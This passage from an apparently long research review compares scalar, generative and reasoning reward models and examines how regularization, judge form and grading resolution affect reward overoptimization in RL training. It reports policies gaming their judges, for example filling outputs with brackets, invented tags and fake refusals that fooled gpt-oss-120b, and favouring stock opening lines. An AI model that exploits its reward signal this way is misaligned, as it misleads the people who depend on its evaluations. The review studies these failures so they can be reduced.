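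|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without regularization, the smaller policy's outputs filled up with brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge, even though the judge had the correct answer. The larger policy ended at 1.9% accuracy. With the gradient penalty, it reached 67.8%, within eight points of the best result under the rules. The judge and the form of its verdicts were the same in both cases, and only the policy's training differed. These are single runs, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

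The KL penalty was less consistent. It kept the larger policy from failing but added only 3.5 points for the smaller one, which is within the variation between seeds. Under the rule-based reward, it lowered the smaller policy's score by eight points. Ackermann and colleagues took the penalty's weight, 0.05, from other experiments without tuning it, so a better weight might have narrowed the gap with the gradient penalty.

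*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) suggests why a KL penalty helps some policies and not others. Among the answers the verifier accepts, the penalty keeps the policy's mix of right and wrong answers close to the starting model's, which helps only if the starting mix is better than the one training would otherwise reach. In one of the paper's tests, where training was already suppressing the exploit, a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The explanation fits the table above because the larger policy solved over a third of the problems before training, so staying near its starting point preserved something useful, while the smaller policy solved almost none.

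It doesn't explain why the penalty failed for Liu and colleagues, whose policies also started out as competent models. Their runs may simply have been long enough to overcome it. In the simplest setting, the policy that best balances reward r against a KL penalty of weight β is

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) · exp(r / β)

With β = 0.1, one extra point of reward justifies making an answer about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely relative to its alternatives. With β = 0.05, the factor is nearly 500 million. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the exact numbers, but penalties this small can only slow the spread of an exploit worth a whole point, and runs of up to 1,200 steps left plenty of time for it to spread.

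*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a trained reward model on a summarization task. Stronger KL penalties kept the policy closer to its starting point, but they led to a lower peak gold score than a method that suppressed updates only where the reward model seemed unreliable.

Regularization matters for scalar reward models too. Ackermann and colleagues trained policies for general conversation against scalar models, this time tuning each penalty. The 3-billion-parameter policy won 26.3% of comparisons with reference answers before training, 44.2% after training without a penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 59.2% with a gradient penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the results, so the gold judge was the same model that the proxy had learned to imitate.

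Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient penalty may steer the policy into a wide, flat region where the judge is wrong. The invented rules that fooled gpt-oss-120b worked on many prompts, so they could belong to such a region. Nobody appears to have tested the gradient penalty against them.

### Set against the differences attributed to form

Ranking the four factors by size would be a mistake because fooled fractions, rubric scores, benchmark averages and win rates have no common unit. But some studies measure two of the factors on one scale. In Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the smaller policy did about as well with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge and a gradient penalty as with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no penalty.

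In Raychev and colleagues' story experiment, direct-answer judges led reasoning judges by about 108 Elo points over the eight matched settings, based on the average of each run's five best ratings. Doubling the size of either kind of judge was associated with a slightly larger gain, so a developer who preferred a reasoning judge could probably have made up the difference by using one about twice as large.

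The judge's training can explain the opposite result from Liu and colleagues, since their reasoning judges kept their advantage only with distillation. Their largest direct-answer judge had more parameters than any of their reasoning judges, so size can't explain the result.

The four-point advantage that Hong and colleagues measured for generative judges over a scalar model is the result these other factors could most easily have affected. Because the rewards reached the policy in different ways, the same penalty weight could have restrained one policy more than another. For Ackermann and colleagues' policies, the choice of regularization alone moved the win rate by 6 to 15 points. Those win rates came from a different judge and different comparison answers, so we can't subtract that change from the four-point gap. But the results show that a mismatch in regularization could plausibly produce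 a gap of about that size between two equally good reward models.

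## Why would the form of the reward model change what a policy can exploit?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a policy might exploit one form of reward model more than another, but much of the evidence comes from theory or static tests. The clearest results from policy training concern scalar models, where two changes to how the model learns led to higher gold scores even though it still returned a single number. So part of the weakness people attribute to scalar heads probably comes from the usual way of training them.

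### Scalar scores can grow without limit

A scalar head multiplies its weights W by the hidden state h, the list of numbers in which the language model represents the prompt and response:

r = W · h = ‖W‖ ‖h‖ cos ψ

Here ‖W‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors, and ψ is the angle between them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trained scalar models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that ‖W‖ stayed close to its starting value of 1. To widen the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer, a model therefore has to rotate or lengthen the hidden states.

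The Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected scores widens, from 0.127 at a gap of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. During training, the difference between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew on average and became much more variable. Hong and colleagues argue that excessive spread in the hidden-state norms is the main source of overoptimization. An unfamiliar answer could then get an extreme score, whatever its quality, because its hidden state has an unusually large norm.

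Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = L_BT + λ · [(1/2B) Σ (r(chosen) + r(rejected))]²

The sum runs over the B pairs in a training batch, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As printed, this formula penalizes only the average score, so a batch with one score of +10 and one of −10 incurs no penalty. The paper's explanation relies on a gradient that pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size, which would follow from penalizing the average squared score. The norms did become less spread out with the penalty, but the paper leaves the reason unclear.

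Much of the evidence comes from static tests of reward models. Hong and colleagues define a reward model as overoptimized when its accuracy improves on familiar data but stalls or falls on new prompts or on answers from new models. By this measure, the regularized models did best in all four test conditions. A loss that widened the gaps further did worse than the ordinary one, as the theory predicts. But a loss that divided out the size of the scores also did worse, so the norm seems to carry some useful information. On RM-Bench, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving the overall score almost unchanged.

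They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy against each of two 3-billion-parameter scalar reward models, one with the penalty and one without. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, served as the gold reference. The training algorithm was RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several answers to the same prompt. In the second half of training, the gold score stagnated with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the penalized one. This is direct evidence that the penalty helps, although the score plateaued rather than fell without it.

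A second test used 8-billion-parameter reward models and had GPT-4 judge the policies on AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary model and 9.02% with the regularized one. The 7% increase reported in the paper's abstract is this 0.6-point gap in relative terms, and a gap that small could easily be chance. The policy's answers were 39% shorter with the regularized model, a much clearer difference. This comparison is less controlled than the first because the ordinary reward model was a checkpoint released by another team.

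A judge that returns a probability or a grade from 0 to 9 can't produce an unbounded score, so it avoids this failure. Bounded scores alone don't prevent exploitation, though, since policies exploited all the direct-answer judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

### Keeping the ability to write text

A scalar head starts with random weights. While it learns, it can distort the features that the language model acquired in pretraining, and those features may be what allows a reward model to handle unfamiliar answers. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to protect them by keeping the old vocabulary layer alongside the new head and training both:

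loss = (1 − α) · L_BT + α · L_text, where L_text = −log σ(β log π(chosen))

Here π(chosen) is the probability that the vocabulary layer assigns to the preferred answer, and α sets the balance between the two goals. Both layers read the same hidden states, so the second term keeps those states useful for writing text. During policy training, the reward still comes from the scalar head.

Yang and colleagues call this scalar model a "generalizable reward model", or GRM. Many other papers use GRM for generative reward models, so the abbreviation can easily mislead readers.

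The researchers trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n selection with up to 405 answers, the gold score rose from zero to 1.5 under the new 7-billion-parameter model, but only to 0.5 under the ordinary scalar model of the same size. With PPO, gold scores under the ordinary scalar models began to fall early while their proxy scores rose, whereas both scores rose together under the new models. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels, the gold score under the new 2-billion-parameter model still peaked above 1.0 without a large decline.

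Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found less protection in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, using the same 2-billion-parameter policy and gold model. With PPO on familiar prompts, the gold score under the text-regularized model rose quickly but then declined. When they trained reward models on one dataset and optimized on prompts from another, the 2-billion-parameter version's gold score rose with PPO but fell during best-of-n selection. The 7-billion-parameter version showed no clear exploitation. Zhang and colleagues were proposing a rival method, and they report that results with the text loss are sensitive to α, so different settings may explain some of the disagreement. Together, the results suggest that the text loss delays overoptimization but doesn't reliably prevent it.

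Their own method adds a second head that predicts separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity. Gold scores under this model kept rising in both settings, even when they computed the reward from the ordinary scalar head alone. Robustness again changed greatly although the form of the reward stayed the same.

Generative judges keep the vocabulary layer, which these results suggest might make them more robust. But fine-tuning can distort a judge's features too, and neither study trained a policy against a generative judge. Freezing the language model leaves its features unchanged, but it lowered accuracy. When Yang and colleagues froze the model and trained only the head, accuracy on familiar data was 63.8%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training.

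### One network, two ways to read the score

DPO makes it possible to use a language model as a reward model without adding a head. The reward for an answer is

r = β log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared these implicit reward models with explicit ones, their term for models with a scalar head. Each pair started from the same language model and learned from the same data with the same Bradley-Terry loss. Only the way of reading out the score differed.

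In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both kinds of model had 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

If the hidden states stay fixed, a training step raises an explicit model's score for any new answer whose hidden state is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's. Hidden states largely capture meaning, so the step also raises the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer. An implicit model's score also depends on the exact tokens, and making one wording more likely can make another less likely. After training on ordinary chat data, explicit models again did better on paraphrases and translations, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics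 and code, which were further from the training data.

An implicit reward model differs from a generative judge, which is asked a question about the answer it scores. Razin and colleagues also examined generative judges, using the probability of "Yes" as the reward, and report that their main conclusions about explicit models hold for these judges.

The algebra makes this unsurprising. The vocabulary layer has a vector of weights u for every token and multiplies it by the hidden state to get that token's score. If we consider only "Yes" and "No", the probability of "Yes" is

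P(Yes) = σ((u_yes − u_no) · h)

A direct-answer judge is a scalar head with weights u_yes − u_no, followed by a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. It has a better starting point, since its weights already distinguish "Yes" from "No" and its prompt asks about the quality of the answer. But the calculation itself gives little reason to expect a policy to exploit the two forms differently.

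A policy constantly changes its wording during training, so a reward model that depends on particular words should be easier to exploit. That prediction is reasonable, but these experiments don't test it, because the evidence consists of theory and accuracy on fixed test sets.

### Does written reasoning close loopholes or open them?

A judge that writes out its reasoning can check an answer step by step. In the streaming-subscription problem, a reasoning verifier found an error that a classifier missed. But the verdict then depends on reasoning that the answer can influence, as when fake refusals fooled gpt-oss-120b. Policies have also exploited judges that write no reasoning, so the reasoning can't be the only weak point.

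Reasoning can only protect a judge if the verdict depends on it. In pairwise judging, this is hard to ensure, because a judge with no sound reason still has an even chance of picking the right answer. Suppose that sound reasoning always leads to the right verdict and that the judge otherwise guesses. If its accuracy is a, the share of its correct verdicts that are lucky guesses is

(1 − a) / a

or 25% at an accuracy of 80%. A mathematics problem has far more possible answers, so a lucky guess is much rarer.

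Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They counted a judge's critique as sound if its main points resembled those of a human critique of the same answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique with 26% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with 34%. The two models were right about 82% and 80% of the time on comparisons from the same dataset, so the formula predicts 22% and 24%. Guessing could account for most of the flawed critiques. Some may not have been flawed, since a judge can have a good reason that the human critic didn't mention.

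They then trained two 7-billion-parameter judges, one rewarded only for correct verdicts and the other given an extra reward when its critique also resembled a human one. The first judge used a narrower vocabulary and relied on general praise such as "comprehensive", "clear" and "engaging". The second more often used words like "incorrect" and "unrelated". A policy could probably satisfy the first judge just by looking thorough.

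Wang and colleagues also trained a policy against each judge for 100 steps of GRPO. On Arena-Hard-V2, the policy from the judge with better critiques won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four language-model judges, and its answers were shorter. This agrees with the evidence from *R-Align* and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that training a judge's reasoning produces a better policy. But it is a single comparison at the end of short runs, without a gold curve, and another policy has exploited the same benchmark. Both judges also reason before scoring, so the result doesn't show whether reasoning is better than a scalar score.

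The study compares its new judge with scalar models only on fixed test sets, and the result depends on model size. Across seven test sets, the best 8-billion-parameter scalar model averaged 68.7%, ahead of the 7-billion-parameter judge at 64.8%. A 32-billion-parameter version of the judge scored 73.0%, slightly more than a 70-billion-parameter scalar model at 71.8%. Small judges may reason too poorly to benefit from reasoning, though the models also differed in training data.

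Raychev and colleagues suggest another possibility for their own judges, that reasoning learned only from verdicts may support the right choice between human-written stories but become unreliable on stories from a changing policy. They did not test this hypothesis.

### When every response gets a 9

Generative and scalar reward models also differ in how finely they grade, which matters because GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If a judge gives all eight responses in a group a 9, every response has an advantage of zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt even if one response is much better than the others.

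The judge's grade probabilities may still differ slightly between responses in ways the printed grades don't show. In the invented example below, the judge puts all its remaining probability on an 8.

| Responses | Probability of a 9 | Most likely grade | Advantage from that grade | Expected score | Advantage from expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.99 | 9 | 0 | 8.99 | +1.34 |
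| 3 and 4 | 0.98 | 9 | 0 | 8.98 | +0.45 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.97 | 9 | 0 | 8.97 | −0.45 |
| 7 and 8 | 0.96 | 9 | 0 | 8.96 | −1.34 |

With expected scores, a spread of three hundredths of a grade is enough to produce a full-strength update.

Sampling one grade for each response instead gives eight 9s about 82% of the time, which leaves no signal. When exactly one grade is an 8, that response gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. Responses 7 and 8 are about four times as likely as responses 1 and 2 to get the 8, so the policy moves in the right direction on average, but any single update depends mostly on chance. Averaging several judgments reduces this noise but takes proportionally more compute.

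Expected scores let the policy keep learning from the judge's slight preferences after the printed whole grades have reached their maximum. This improves the policy if those preferences track quality, but GRPO amplifies them just as strongly if they reflect the judge's errors, so a finer reward isn't necessarily safer. With whole grades, training would stop once they reached the maximum, which might prevent further exploitation but wouldn't remove any trick the policy had already learned.

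A scalar head almost never produces a tie, so it behaves like the expected scores in the table. A reasoning judge probably behaves more like the printed grades. Once it has written an analysis that favours a 9, it is likely to put nearly all its probability on that grade, and most of the variation between runs comes from differences in the analysis.

None of the experiments compared here changed only the resolution of the reward. *Think-RM* came closest, with one judge that picked a winner and another that graded the strength of the preference. The policies trained with these judges had almost the same length-controlled win rates, but the judges also differed in their training data.

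Resolution is unlikely to explain why the two main studies disagree. Both kinds of judge in the story experiment returned only a choice between two stories, and Liu and colleagues' ranking also held with pairwise judges.

### Equal accuracy, different gradients

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes and still train very different policies. Raychev and colleagues show why with a short identity for DPO. Take two stories, and call the one that the gold judge prefers "better" and the other "worse". The margin is

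Δ = log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))

If the training judge agrees with the gold judge, the DPO loss for this pair is ℓ₊ = −log σ(βΔ). If it disagrees, the winner and loser swap places, and the loss is ℓ₋ = −log σ(−βΔ). Since σ(u) / σ(−u) = eᵘ, subtracting one from the other leaves

ℓ₋ − ℓ₊ = βΔ

and taking the gradient of both sides gives

∇ℓ₋ − ∇ℓ₊ = β∇Δ

Each wrong verdict changes the gradient by β∇Δ, where Δ is that pair's margin. β is the same for every pair, but ∇Δ depends on the two stories. Over a batch, the errors add up to β times the sum of ∇Δ over the misjudged pairs. Accuracy measures how many pairs were misjudged, but not the direction in which each one pushes the policy.

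Suppose a batch has 100 pairs of stories, and in 20 of them the worse story opens with a stock line. Two judges are each 80% accurate, but one makes its 20 mistakes at random, about 4 of them on the stock-line pairs, while the other makes all 20 on those pairs. At the first training step, Δ is zero and every pair has the same weight. Under the first judge, about 16 of the stock-line pairs push the policy away from the line and about 4 push it towards the line. Under the second, all 20 push it towards the line, and the policy starts learning to use it.

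A smaller β wouldn't solve this, because at the first step it shrinks the correct part of the gradient by the same factor. In separate runs with a direct-answer judge, Raychev and colleagues got their best gold ratings from the smallest β they tried. The peak gold rating rose from under 400 points at β = 0.1 to more than 1,100 at β = 0.002.

The judge also affects which pairs the policy learns from, because Raychev and colleagues dropped any pair whose verdicts in the two presentation orders cancelled out. For example, a judge that picks the better story 70% of the time, independently in each order, picks it twice in 49% of cases and the worse one twice in 9%. Training drops the other 42% of pairs and keeps 58%, with about 84% of their labels correct. A judge that is right on 70% of pairs but always gives the same verdict in both orders keeps every pair, with 70% of the labels correct. The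 first judge supplies fewer but cleaner labels, even though both are equally accurate on single verdicts. Reasoning judges that sample their analysis may well behave more like the first, though Raychev and colleagues don't report how many pairs they dropped for each kind of judge.

The identity is exact, but it only shows that reward models with equal accuracy can produce different training signals. The researchers could not measure how much this difference contributed to the story results because they did not save the margin and gradient for each pair. The evidence for the broader idea is stronger in mathematics, where Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure predicted which exploit came first.
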